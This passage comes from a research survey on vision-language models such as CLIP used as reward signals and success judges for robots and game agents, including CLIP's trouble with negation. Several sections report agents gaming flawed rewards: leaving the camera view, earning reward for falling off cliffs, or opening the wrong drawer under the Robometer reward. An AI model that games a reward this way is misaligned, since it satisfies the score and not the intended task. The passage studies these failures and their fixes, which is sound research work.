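| Background with no robot | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

The plain cosine gives the standing robot the higher score, and regularization corrects this. But at full strength ($\alpha = 1$), a picture with no robot also scores higher than the standing robot, so an agent could score well by leaving the camera's view. This is one reason to use a smaller $\alpha$, and Rocamonde and colleagues found that most values between 0 and 1 worked better than either endpoint.

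An earlier approach used an opposite instead of a neutral description. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022), in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?*, introduced a framework called ZeST, one version of which compares changes: from the robot's initial image to its current one, and from a starting description to a goal. Adeniji, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a reward in this style as

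$$r_i = \big(F(s_i)-F(s_0)\big)\cdot\big(L(x)-L(x_0)\big).$$

Here $F$ and $L$ are CLIP's image and text encoders, $s_i$ is the current image, and $s_0$ is the first image of the episode. The instruction $x$ is a phrase such as "open microwave", and $x_0$ is its opposite, "close microwave". Both instructions mention a microwave, so the subtraction cancels most of what they share and leaves the direction from closed to open. This works only if the encoder separates the opposites well.

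Subtracting the initial image can't change which frame of an episode scores highest, because the term with $s_0$ in the expanded formula is the same number throughout the episode. Unlike the goal-baseline reward, which is highest at $g$, the ZeST-style reward has no peak at the goal, because it keeps growing with any further change in the right direction.

Adeniji and colleagues plotted this reward and two similar ones over successful robot episodes and found them too noisy to train on alone. So they used such rewards only for pretraining, then switched to a hand-written reward. In one test with a different encoder, pretraining on snippets of Shakespeare worked about as well as pretraining on relevant instructions, until they added a bonus for exploring. Apparently much of the benefit came from having a varied reward to pursue, regardless of the text used to compute it.

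### Five poses out of eight

Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid on eight poses with the plain cosine. For each pose, they took the version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. One of them then watched 100 episodes and counted each as a success if the humanoid held the pose for at least half of it.

| Target description | Success rate |
|---|---|
| "a humanoid robot kneeling" | 100% |
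| "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |
| "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | 0% |

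These results are good, given that each task was described in only one sentence. The only rater was also an author, which is a weak safeguard against bias, but the criteria were concrete (kneeling required both knees on the floor and no loss of balance), and the researchers published videos.

They attribute the failures to limits in CLIP's ability. Crossed arms and hands on hips look much like ordinary standing, and they suspect that CLIP can't tell the difference. The explanation is plausible. Their criteria for crossed arms exclude hands that touch without crossing, which suggests that some agents did roughly that, a false positive in this report's terms. For standing on one leg, however, they guess that the simulated robot's round feet may make the pose physically impossible, in which case a better encoder would not help. Regularization didn't fix any of the three poses, and stronger settings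 made them worse.

Success depended on how the simulator drew the scene. With the original graphics and camera, the humanoid knelt successfully in 36% of episodes. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. A person could presumably recognize kneeling in all three versions, but CLIP learned from captioned images on the internet, few of which look like scenes from a bare physics simulator.

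The same problem appeared in MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a car must reach the top of a hill. Agents failed with the original line drawing and succeeded with a textured hill and car. *ARM-FM* (2025) reports a more extreme case in MiniGrid, a set of puzzles in which a red triangle moves between colored squares. CLIP with goal-baseline regularization produced no progress on any of the tasks tested.

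In CartPole, where an agent balances a pole on a cart, Rocamonde and colleagues also had to remove the rule that ends an episode when the pole falls. With that rule in place, the agent would learn to balance the pole from any reward that is always positive, because longer episodes accumulate more reward. Its success would therefore not have been evidence that CLIP recognized an upright pole.

### Smooth agreement, sudden success

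The researchers trained agents to kneel using four CLIP models of different sizes, with two runs per model. Agents trained with the largest model always succeeded, and agents trained with the three smaller ones never did.

They also measured how well each model's scores agreed with human labels of individual frames. For a goal that a frame either meets or doesn't, their measure (called EPIC distance) reduces to

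$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the CLIP score and the label. A distance of 0 means perfect agreement, and about 0.71 means no correlation. The distance fell smoothly as the models grew, with no jump where success went from 0% to 100%.

A likely reason is that correlation depends on all the frames, while training pushes the agent toward the highest-scoring ones. Suppose kneeling frames score 0.30, standing frames score 0.20, and one awkward crouch scores 0.32. The correlation is high, but the agent learns the crouch. If a slightly better encoder lowers the crouch to 0.29, the correlation barely changes, but the agent learns to kneel. The choice of frames may also have hidden such errors. All the labeled frames came from a training run with the largest model, so they may not include the poses that agents found when training with smaller models.

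Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind also found that larger models helped. In *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, they rewarded agents in a simulated house when CLIP gave the requested goal a high enough probability relative to other possible goals. Increasing CLIP from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made these rewards more accurate and the agents more successful. They saw no reward hacking during the training they ran, although the CLIP reward still differed systematically from the true reward.

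### What "kneeling" leaves out

Rocamonde and colleagues expected larger models to overcome most of the failures. They also warned that a reward will be wrong if the text doesn't say enough about what the person intends, and that this risk grows with more complex tasks. They recommended that users monitor trained agents independently.

Even "kneeling" leaves out much of what a person would probably want from a real robot, such as going down gently, without wasting energy or hitting anyone. The agent receives reward for every frame in the pose, with later frames discounted by 5% per step, so it gets more reward by kneeling sooner. If dropping hard onto its knees is quickest, the reward favors that. The human check also counted only time in the pose, not how the humanoid got there. This matters little in a simulator, but a hard drop could break a physical robot's knees.

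A longer sentence may not help, because a single frame doesn't show speed or force. A frame from a gentle descent can look exactly like a frame from a fall.

Sometimes, though, a description implies more about how something is done than it states. In *MVR*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a humanoid that had learned to sit from a hand-written reward, which was high whenever the robot was close to the chair, even if it was perched on the edge or sitting on a chair leg. Another reward, which they derived from how well videos matched "a humanoid robot sitting on a chair", scored those poses lower. People in videos mostly sit on chairs properly, so an odd way of sitting matches the description less well. On the harder of two sitting tasks, adding this reward raised the average score from 512 to 757 out of 1,000.

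Another option is to write safety into the text. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) scored pictures from driving simulators against descriptions of good driving and of danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". With CLIP, the share of episodes with very high collision costs fell from 31.6% to 19.4% in the hardest traffic setting but rose from 14.0% to 32.7% in the easiest. The improvement is ambiguous because agents trained with CLIP also had a much larger share of episodes with no collisions and almost no reward, so some of those cars may have driven less.

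They then checked a racing simulator for early warnings and found that the danger score was lower on average shortly before a collision than at other times. CLIP's score for a caption about an imminent crash was no use as a warning, even though the caption clearly described what to avoid.

### Whether larger encoders solved it

Luo and colleagues also reran VLM-RM on a newer set of humanoid tasks, adding its score to each task's hand-written reward. They used the second-largest of the four encoders from the kneeling test. VLM-RM did better than the same algorithm without CLIP at standing and at two balancing tasks, but worse at sitting. On running, adding CLIP lowered the average score from 648 to 15.

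Running requires the legs to alternate, but the reward scores each frame separately, so the agent does best by repeating whichever pose best matches "running". The encoder is right to score that pose highly, because "running" accurately describes a photograph of a runner in mid-stride. A larger encoder would give it an equally high score.

The paper's own method scores videos instead. It takes the fit scores of two videos, uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn them into a probability that one matches the task better, and trains a model to predict those probabilities from the robot's physical state. This is how a preference model is trained, except that fit scores replace human judgments. With this method, running reached 749.

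Recent comparisons of encoder size are less clear than the kneeling result. Luo and colleagues tried video encoders with 150 million and 428 million parameters. The larger one did better on three of four tasks, but the difference on the standing task was less than one point, and the smaller encoder's results on the running task varied so much between runs that the gap could be chance. Tetteh and Fleming found no clear gain from a CLIP model nearly three times as large, although no agent in that simulator completed the route with either model. Neither study tested a model as large as the one with which kneeling suddenly worked, so the 2023 scaling claim remains plausible for recognizing poses and largely untested beyond that.

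An encoder's input resolution also matters, not just its size. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) used a small CLIP model that takes about 5 milliseconds per frame. The score rewarded similarity to the goal text and penalized similarity to the initial image, and it rose on 13 of 18 steps toward completion. It tracked a drawer opening well but had trouble with a peg going into a hole, because the peg was only about seven pixels wide in the image CLIP received. Adding parameters to the model would not increase that resolution. *Preference VLM* (2025) likewise describes CLIP similarity as often too coarse for fine manipulation, and proposes fine-tuning with human feedback.

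Roboticists therefore now use contrastive encoders mostly as a low-compute supplement to other rewards or as a baseline. The competing models in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) are trained to score a robot's progress, including one that rates a whole attempt from 1 to 5.

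## Game agents rewarded for matching an instruction

A single picture can show that a robot is kneeling, but not that an agent picked up a tool and then fixed a machine. A score for how well the agent followed that instruction has to reflect both actions and their order. In *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such scores do this, and their agents learned less with the scores than with no instructions at all.

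They used three games that rarely give rewards of their own. In Montezuma's Revenge, an old Atari game, the player looks for keys and treasure in a series of dangerous rooms. In the Minigrid task, the player must touch at least three objects in the right order in a maze of nine small rooms. Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which the player must find food and water, fight off monsters and, in this version, mine a diamond. Each game came with a walkthrough of short instructions, such as "climb down the right ladder", and the walkthrough for Montezuma's Revenge had 97 of them.

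The agent worked on one instruction at a time. At each step, a program embedded the current instruction and the agent's trajectory (a record of what it had just seen and done), then added the cosine similarity of the two embeddings to the game's own reward. Once the similarity rewards for an instruction totaled 2.0, the program moved on to the next one. If a spot in a room scores 0.25 per step on an instruction, an agent that loiters there reaches 2.0 in eight steps, and the program then treats the instruction as done.

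The researchers tested two such rewards. Pixl2R uses only the latest frame, while ELLM- uses several. Both used a version of CLIP that the researchers fine-tuned on expert play.

### Backwards, out of order or half done

To find out what affected the scores, Huang and colleagues took matching pairs of trajectories and instructions and altered one side so that they no longer matched. They played the frames in reverse, so that an agent seemed to climb up the ladder it had climbed down. They changed "do X" to "do not do X". They joined two trajectories and their two instructions, then swapped the order of only the trajectories or only the instructions. They also removed one of the two trajectories but kept both instructions, so that the agent did only one of the two things it was told to do. The altered pairs should have scored about as low as random mismatches, but their scores stayed high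 in all three games.

The fine-tuning had even included similar spoiled pairs as examples of what not to match. The failure on order is a separate problem from CLIP's trouble with "not", and training could not have solved it for Pixl2R, because one frame doesn't show what happened first.

The paper treats all the spoiled pairs as failures to follow the instruction, which is too strict for the pairs that kept both trajectories and dropped the second instruction. An agent that climbed the ladder and then jumped over a skull did climb the ladder, so a high score for "climb the ladder" is correct.

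During training, agents learned to collect rewards that took little effort. In Montezuma's Revenge, they tended to do easy things, such as moving in the right direction, and to skip the well-timed jumps. Maps of the rewards showed that agents earned them across large parts of each room, including for falling off cliffs. Perhaps a frame from a fall looks much like a frame from a successful jump.

### Worse than no instructions

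The main comparison was with DEIR, a novelty reward that contains no information about the task. An agent receives this type of reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Yu and colleagues describe several ways to measure unfamiliarity, such as counting earlier visits or checking how badly a model predicts what happens next.

Averaged over the three games, Pixl2R did 49% worse than DEIR and ELLM- did 41% worse. The gaps varied widely by game. Pixl2R did 18% worse in Montezuma's Revenge, 52% worse in Crafter and 78% worse in Minigrid. Both similarity rewards also did worse than the game's own reward alone, although the difference was very small in Montezuma's Revenge.

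False positives probably don't explain all of this. In Minigrid, agents also reached many goals without getting the reward, which the researchers attribute to the game's abstract graphics (the humanoid in the bare simulator had a similar problem). In Crafter, the walkthrough left out some things agents needed to know, such as what to do when zombies attack, so even an agent that followed it faithfully could do badly.

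On held-out examples from Crafter, about 98% of the matches the fine-tuned model accepted were correct, yet agents trained with it did poorly. Huang and colleagues explain that agents run into situations unlike the held-out examples, where false positives are common. That is very plausible, but a bad walkthrough would also make agents do poorly.

### Which error does more harm

To compare the two kinds of error, the researchers built two artificial scorers from the correct answers and deliberately added errors. One left out the reward for x% of the subgoals. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at places covering x% of the map. Agents did worse with the second scorer.

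These errors differ in size, though. Suppose a map has ten subgoals worth 1 each and a thousand places. At x = 10, the first scorer withholds one reward worth 1. The second adds a hundred false rewards worth 10 in total, as much as all the real ones.

A more informative experiment in the appendix required agents to get through three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, with rewards computed from their true position. The novelty reward was RND, a method related to DEIR.

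| Added to the game's own reward | Runs that reached the exit |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| Accurate instruction rewards | 100% |
| Novelty | 100% |
| Novelty and accurate instruction rewards | 100% |
| Novelty and small rewards for getting near each target | 73.3% |
| Novelty and instruction rewards in any order | 16.7% |

In the last row, agents kept walking toward the exit door, because the final instruction was to walk there. They didn't have the key.

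The researchers count novelty alone as the extreme case of false negatives, since it omits every instruction reward. It still succeeded every time, while false positives led to failures. But in the first two rows, where there was no novelty reward, every agent got out with instruction rewards and none did without them. False negatives did little harm in this game only because the novelty reward also encouraged the agent to explore.

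The novelty agents also learned faster than agents given only accurate instruction rewards. They had discovered that they could jump straight to a rope, whereas even a perfectly accurate fit score would have rewarded them for following the walkthrough's slower route down a ladder and across a conveyor belt.

### The argument from pessimism

Huang and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why false positives should be worse. They treat the fit score as an estimate $h(s)$ of how much reward an agent can still earn from situation $s$ if it plays as well as possible. The true amount is $V^*(s)$. Let $r(s,a)$ be the immediate reward for action $a$, $s'$ the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards. The estimate is pessimistic if, in every situation,

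$$\max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\, h(s') \,\big] \ge h(s).$$

In other words, looking one step ahead never reveals that the estimate was too high.

If a goal is worth 1 and the discount is 0.9 per step, the true value ten steps from the goal is $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.35. A false positive that makes the agent seem only two steps away raises the estimate to $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If the estimates for neighboring situations are correct, the best next step leads to a value of $0.9^9$, which is about 0.35 after discounting. This is less than 0.81, so the single overestimate violates the condition.

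The condition matters because of a result by Cheng and colleagues from 2021. It limits how much performance an agent can lose through bad estimates, and the limit is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\Big[\sum_t (\beta\gamma)^{t-1}\big(V^*(s_t)-h(s_t)\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\big(h(s_t)-\tilde V^*(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The first sum adds up underestimates along the route of an ideal agent, $\pi^*$. The second adds up overestimates along the route of the agent in training, $\pi$. The setting $\beta$, between 0 and 1, reduces the influence of the estimates as it rises, and $\tilde V^*$ is the best achievable value once the estimates are part of the reward. If the estimates are pessimistic, the second sum can't be positive. If they aren't, the agent may move toward overestimated places, which increases the sum and can draw the agent toward more of them. Underestimates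 don't compound this way, because the ideal route doesn't depend on what the agent in training has learned.

This is a good account of how an agent gets stuck at the bottom of a cliff, but it proves less than the paper suggests. A higher limit on the loss doesn't mean a larger loss. False negatives also raise the limit, because lowering $h$ on the ideal route makes the first sum larger, so concluding that they leave it unchanged understates their effect. The appendix also defines $h$ as the true value multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, so it can never be too high. The argument needs $h$ to start from a guess at the true value, as it does in the main text.

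The researchers concede that their games had extremely sparse rewards, which may exaggerate the harm from false positives. They add that rewarding an agent for partly completing a task can sometimes help exploration, provided the reward is conservative.

### A one-time reward with a discount

Their repair, called BiMI (binary mutual information), replaces the cosine with

$$R = \max\big(\mathbf{1}[p \ge q] - p(l),\, 0\big).$$

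Here $p$ is the fit score for instruction $l$, and $\mathbf{1}[p \ge q]$ is 1 if the score reaches a threshold $q$ and 0 otherwise. The last term, $p(l)$, is the share of steps in the previous round of play at which the score reached that threshold. The program receives the reward only once for each instruction, then moves to the next.

To set the threshold, the researchers score trajectories that match their instructions and choose a value that at least 90% of them should pass. With 100 trajectories, that would be roughly the tenth-lowest score. The published pseudocode takes the 90th percentile instead of the 10th, which would reject about nine true matches in ten. This is presumably an error in the write-up, since the fine-tuned models recognized 95% to 98% of true matches, but it would affect anyone who copied the code.

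Suppose "jump to grab the key" passed the threshold at 2% of steps in the previous round. The next time it passes, the agent earns 1 − 0.02 = 0.98. If "climb the ladder" passed at 60% of steps, mostly while the agent was doing something else, the agent earns only 0.40 the next time it passes. The old system could have given 2.0 for either instruction. A score below the threshold earns nothing, because taking the maximum with 0 prevents a negative reward.

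Before a simplification, the discounted reward was $\log p(l|\tau) - \log p(l)$, where $\tau$ is the trajectory. This is the same log ratio that contrastive training is meant to estimate, except that $p(l)$ comes from the agent's recent play. If the encoder detects ladders everywhere in a particular game, the agent therefore no longer earns much reward for them.

| Added to the game's own reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
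|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty (DEIR) | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| Pixl2R with BiMI, and novelty | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| ELLM- with BiMI | 0.156 | 33.6 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- with BiMI, and novelty | 0.279 | 56.2 | 13.1 |

The scores combine success rates on all subtasks, and higher is better. BiMI improved the scores of both similarity rewards in Montezuma's Revenge and Minigrid, by up to about 200%, but on its own it never scored higher than the novelty reward. Combined with novelty, it scored 53% to 60% higher than novelty alone in Montezuma's Revenge, about the same in Minigrid and much lower in Crafter.

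In Crafter, the discount backfired because a player must drink repeatedly to survive, so the reward for drinking shrank even though the agent was doing the right thing. With the threshold and one-time reward but no discount, both reward functions did slightly better than their original versions. The discount can't distinguish an instruction that the encoder matches too easily from one that the agent actually carries out often.

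BiMI doesn't make the score sensitive to order or completion, either. It filters out middling scores, but a reversed trajectory that scores as high as a correct one still passes. The false match also advances the walkthrough past a step the agent never took.

### Judges that answer yes or no

By 2026, many robotics researchers had replaced cosine similarity with a generative vision-language model, which takes in a video and answers questions in text. They ask it whether the robot carried out its instruction. This still measures how well the attempt matches the instruction, but the model receives a video of the whole attempt and can in principle check the order of events and the final result.

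These judges can also be too lenient. In *VLAW*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) used one to sort simulated attempts by a robot arm at tasks such as stacking blocks and scooping nuts. They compared its plain yes/no answers with their own labels for 40 attempts. The judge accepted 15 of the 22 successes and 8 of the 18 failures, so about a third of the attempts it accepted had failed. They therefore accepted an attempt only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and they report that this greatly reduced the false positives. The stricter threshold can't have recovered any of the 7 missed successes, since it only rejects more attempts.

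This tradeoff suited their purpose because they could easily generate 500 simulated attempts per task, so discarding some good ones did little harm. Two rounds of training on the accepted attempts and on successful real ones raised the robot's average success rate from 46% to 87%, compared with 75% when training on the real successes alone.

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, with a general-purpose judge's yes/no answers as the only reward. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The judge often answered yes too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the object.

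Their repair leaves the judge as it is and rewrites the instruction. A second model proposes new wordings, and the program tests each on clips from a few demonstrations, usually three to ten, keeping a wording if it increases

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01 \times \text{TPR},$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. This is an extreme preference for false negatives. A wording that makes the judge answer no to everything scores exactly 1.00. One that rejects 98% of unfinished clips and accepts 95% of finished ones is obviously more useful but scores only 0.9895. The researchers knew about this trap, from which the search rarely escaped, so they ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result. The rewritten instructions led to better robots in simulation and also worked on a real one.

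*RoboReward* (2026) treats both errors as serious. In its examples, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robots, gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey dangling above the towel it was supposed to lie on, and 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed. Rewarding failures reinforces the wrong behavior, and underrating successes weakens the signal the robot learns from.

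Three examples or 40 labels are weak evidence about judges in general. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 judges on 2,197 robot attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 0.50. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.77. On assembly tasks that depend on precise contact between parts, no judge exceeded 0.60. The test didn't include the largest commercial models of 2026, which may do better.

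All five judges trained specifically to detect robot failures scored below the general models they were built from, although two of the gaps were negligible. One of the five, RoboFAC-7B, had a published accuracy of 80.6%. But about 80% of the attempts in its original test were failures, and in *FailBench* it labeled 58 of 60 attempts from the same source as failures, including 28 of the 30 successes.

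The stronger general models seem to err in the other direction. Navasardyan and colleagues read some of the reasoning written by Gemma 4, the best open model in the test, and found that it often mentioned a doubtful detail and then assumed success. After a robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, the reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. More reasoning would not obviously help, because Gemma's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the video to the area that decided the outcome raised Gemini's balanced accuracy by 2.3 points, correcting 223 judgments but making 160 correct ones wrong.

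The labels used to check such judges can also be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of failed robot runs in which about a quarter involved either a success condition missing from the instruction or a check that contradicted the instruction.

### Opening the wrong drawer

A rising success rate during training is not enough to show that the reward works, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) demonstrate in *CriticHack*. They told a simulated robot to open the middle of several drawers and rewarded it with Robometer, a model that estimates from video frames whether an attempt succeeded. Training raised the success rate from 17.2% to 27.4%, but the share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the drawer above instead also rose, from 14.1% to 25.0%. With a reward based on the simulator's record of the middle drawer, success rose by 13.9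 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

The effect carried over to a real robot arm. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of its attempts before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record.

Robometer looked accurate beforehand. Given a random success and a random failure from the untrained robot's attempts, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But when the failure was a wrong-drawer attempt, it did so only 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with about 91% for all other failures. Wrong-drawer attempts made up only about 17% of the failures, so the weakness is almost completely hidden in the weighted average, 0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.85.

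The paper explains the joint rise with a standard formula. If training maximizes reward with a penalty for straying from the original behavior, the ideal result multiplies each attempt's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. $r$ is the attempt's reward, and $\beta$ (not the setting in the earlier formula) is the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, a type of outcome becomes more common exactly when its average reward exceeds the average for all attempts.

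On the drawer task, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. A rough calculation that gives every attempt the average score of its type and sets $\beta$ to 0.5 predicts that successes rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, close to what happened. Wrong-drawer failures became more common, despite scoring slightly lower than successes on average, because they scored well above the average attempt.

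This also helps explain why false positives were so harmful in the sparse games. When an agent earns almost nothing, even a small false reward is far above its average. The same reward would attract an agent much less if it already succeeded most of the time.

Luo and colleagues turn the formula into a check that a developer can run before training. The developer records a few hundred attempts by the untrained robot, labels them, and compares the average reward for the suspicious failures with the average for the attempts those failures could replace. The comparison correctly predicted whether such failures would increase in all nine studies, and seven of the predictions were made before training. In one study, the robot had to stack a red cube with a similar decoy nearby, and stacks with the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69%.

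The researchers tried to fix the reward by scoring each attempt on the correct instruction and subtracting its score on an instruction that named the other drawer. Wrong-drawer failures still ranked above successes, because Robometer identified the task as opening a drawer but did not identify which drawer the instruction meant.

The successful fix changed the images given to Robometer. After each attempt, the simulator returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting position and rendered the frames again. In the new frames, a robot that had opened the wrong drawer appeared to have accomplished nothing. With this reward, success rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as with the simulator's own record. The method needs a simulator during training, and it removes only the credit for moving the wrong object. If the robot moves the right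 drawer but stops just short of opening it, the new frames look the same as the old ones.

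## Captions that say what is absent

The similarity rewards in the game experiments hardly changed when "do X" became "do not do X". CLIP has the same weakness with captions, and researchers have traced it to the layers that process the word "no". This weakness matters for rewards because people often want something left out. A developer who wants pictures of a deserted street might reward an image generator for matching "no people in the street". If the "no" has little effect on the score, pictures of crowds could earn the highest reward.

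### Four captions and a motorbike

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built NegBench, a benchmark with about 79,000 test examples. For photographs, they started from collections such as COCO and VOC2007, which list the objects in each picture. For each picture, they chose some objects that were present and some that were absent but often appear with them, such as a missing fork in a picture of people at a table. They put these objects into template sentences, which a language model then rephrased to sound more natural.

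In the retrieval task, the model had to find the picture that matched an ordinary caption plus a statement such as "There is no fork in the image." The original CLIP put the right COCO picture among its top five 54.8% of the time with ordinary captions and 48.0% of the time with the added statements.

The multiple-choice task shows one picture with four captions, and the caption with the highest fit score counts as the model's answer. Captions can be affirmative ("This image includes A"), negated ("This image does not include B") or mixed ("This image includes A but not B"). Wrong captions affirm something absent, deny something present, or both. One question from VOC2007 uses a picture with a motorbike and no person.

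| Caption | Correct? | Objects named |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no person in this image." | Yes | person |
| "This image shows a person, but no motorbike is included." | No | person, motorbike |
| "A person is present in this image." | No | person |
| "This image does not feature a motorbike." | No | motorbike |

Without "no" and "not", the last caption would be the best description, because the motorbike is the only thing it names. A scorer that ignores these words will therefore pick the caption that says there is no motorbike. CLIP often made this kind of mistake. On VOC2007, it correctly answered 82% of the questions with affirmative answers but only 3% of those with negated answers, where guessing would get 25%.

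Alhamoud and colleagues call this "affirmation bias", meaning that CLIP-like models tend to disregard words such as "no" and treat a denial like the matching affirmation. CLIP picked negated captions too often because they named things in the picture, so the name is slightly misleading.

Negation probably has some effect. Otherwise, "includes a motorbike" and "does not include a motorbike" would get the same score, and CLIP would get only about half of the affirmative questions right. Negation seems to lower the score a little, but much less than naming the wrong object does.

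CLIP's overall accuracy is less certain. The main text gives 39% on COCO, while a table in the appendix gives 16% without explaining the difference. The appendix gives 14% for VOC2007, which can't come from the same test as the 82%. About a third of the questions have affirmative answers, so getting 82% of those right would make overall accuracy at least 27%. Larger versions of CLIP did no better in the main comparison, unlike in the kneeling experiment.

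### Why training rarely depends on "no"

Captions mostly describe what a picture contains. In *Know "No" Better*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found negation words in 0.70% of captions (2.91 million of 414 million) in LAION-400M, a dataset used to train many public CLIP models. Even this overstates how many captions could teach an encoder what the absence of something looks like, because some negation words don't describe anything missing from the picture. One caption for a picture of ribs includes "You will NOT fail with this technique", and another, about changing a car battery, includes "WITHOUT losing settings".

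Contrastive training makes the problem worse, because a word like "no" helps only if a batch contains two captions that differ in little else, such as "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026), in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, point out that this rarely happens even in very large batches. If negation words were as frequent as they are in LAION, a batch of 2,048 captions would contain about 14 with one, and nearly all of the others would name different things, so an encoder can get a low loss by matching nouns.

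### Present in the encoder, weak in the score

CLIP's text encoder does process negation. *How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, Mosteiro and Gatt, 2024) tested CLIP on pictures paired with two sentences, such as "There are giraffes" and "There are no giraffes", only one of which fit the picture. CLIP gave the right sentence the higher score 69% of the time.

To find where the "no" took effect, they ran the affirmative sentence through the encoder and replaced its internal values with those from the negated sentence, at one layer and one word position at a time. Then they measured how much of the original difference in scores each replacement restored. Up to the third layer, the effect was mainly at the position of "no". At the fourth layer it moved to the last two positions, and from the eighth layer on it was concentrated at the final position, which CLIP uses to produce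 the embedding.

A small share of the encoder's attention heads, the parts that move information between positions, responded specifically to "no". They behaved the same way whether CLIP's answer was right or wrong, so they can't explain the mistakes, and Quantmeyer and colleagues say they don't know what causes them. Some of the mistakes may not be about language, since CLIP's accuracy was 85% when the object took up at least a tenth of the picture.

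Sammani and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the text encoder's internal values to tell 4,000 captions from their negated versions. Using values from the fourth layer, it was right at least 99% of the time in all three CLIP models they tested. Information about negation is therefore still present at that layer, but the classifier only had to detect that a caption contained a negation, which is easier than working out what the caption denies.

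The final score can still fail to use information that the text embedding contains. Let $t$ be the embedding of a caption, $v_1$ that of a crowded street and $v_2$ that of the same street when empty, all scaled to length 1. The difference between the two pictures' scores is

$$t\cdot v_1 - t\cdot v_2 = t\cdot(v_1-v_2).$$

Adding "no" to the caption changes $t$, but this affects the difference in scores only to the extent that the change points along $v_1-v_2$, the direction from the empty street to the crowded one. Affirmative and negated captions could form two completely separate groups, and the crowded street would still score higher if the groups were separated in a direction in which the two pictures don't differ. The embedding would then contain the negation, but the negation would have no effect on the ranking.

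### Fine-tuning on negated captions

The obvious fix is to train CLIP further on captions that contain negation. *Learn "No" to Say "Yes" Better* (2024) reports that *CoN-CLIP*, an early attempt, scored above 99% on its own test for captions with "not" or "without" and 97% for the simplest captions with "no". But Park and colleagues point out that the negated caption is always the wrong answer in this test. A model can therefore get full marks by giving a low score to any caption with a negation.

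Alhamoud and colleagues found that CoN-CLIP placed negated captions near a single point, regardless of which object they described as absent. Sammani and colleagues saw the result in searches, where CoN-CLIP returned pictures of a toilet for "a kitchen with no fridge". Such an encoder would be nearly useless as a reward for negated target captions, because it would give the highest scores to much the same pictures for all of them.

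Park and colleagues chose the training data for their version, NegationCLIP, more carefully. They used a language model to suggest objects that one might expect in a picture based on its caption, a second model to check that those objects were absent, and the first model again to add the absence to the caption. To cover negated actions and attributes, they made more captions from questions that people had answered "no" to about pictures. They then fine-tuned only the text encoder, using about 229,000 pairs in total.

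For the smallest model, accuracy on sentence pairs like those about the giraffes rose from 71% to 80%. On a harder test, which asks which of two image patches fits a negated phrase, accuracy rose from 58% to 64%; random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, fell by about one point. When the captions listed random objects as absent instead of plausible ones, accuracy on the first test was about 74%.

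Alhamoud and colleagues used far more data, about 70 million synthetic captions. Fine-tuning on the 30 million written for ordinary contrastive training raised CLIP's multiple-choice accuracy on COCO from 39% to 47%. Adding the rest as multiple-choice questions, with a loss that rewarded the right answer directly, raised it to 54%. But the multiple-choice training also made the model worse at matching ordinary captions to pictures. It found the right picture 54.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for a model fine-tuned on the same pictures with their original captions.

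### How much of the gain is about negation

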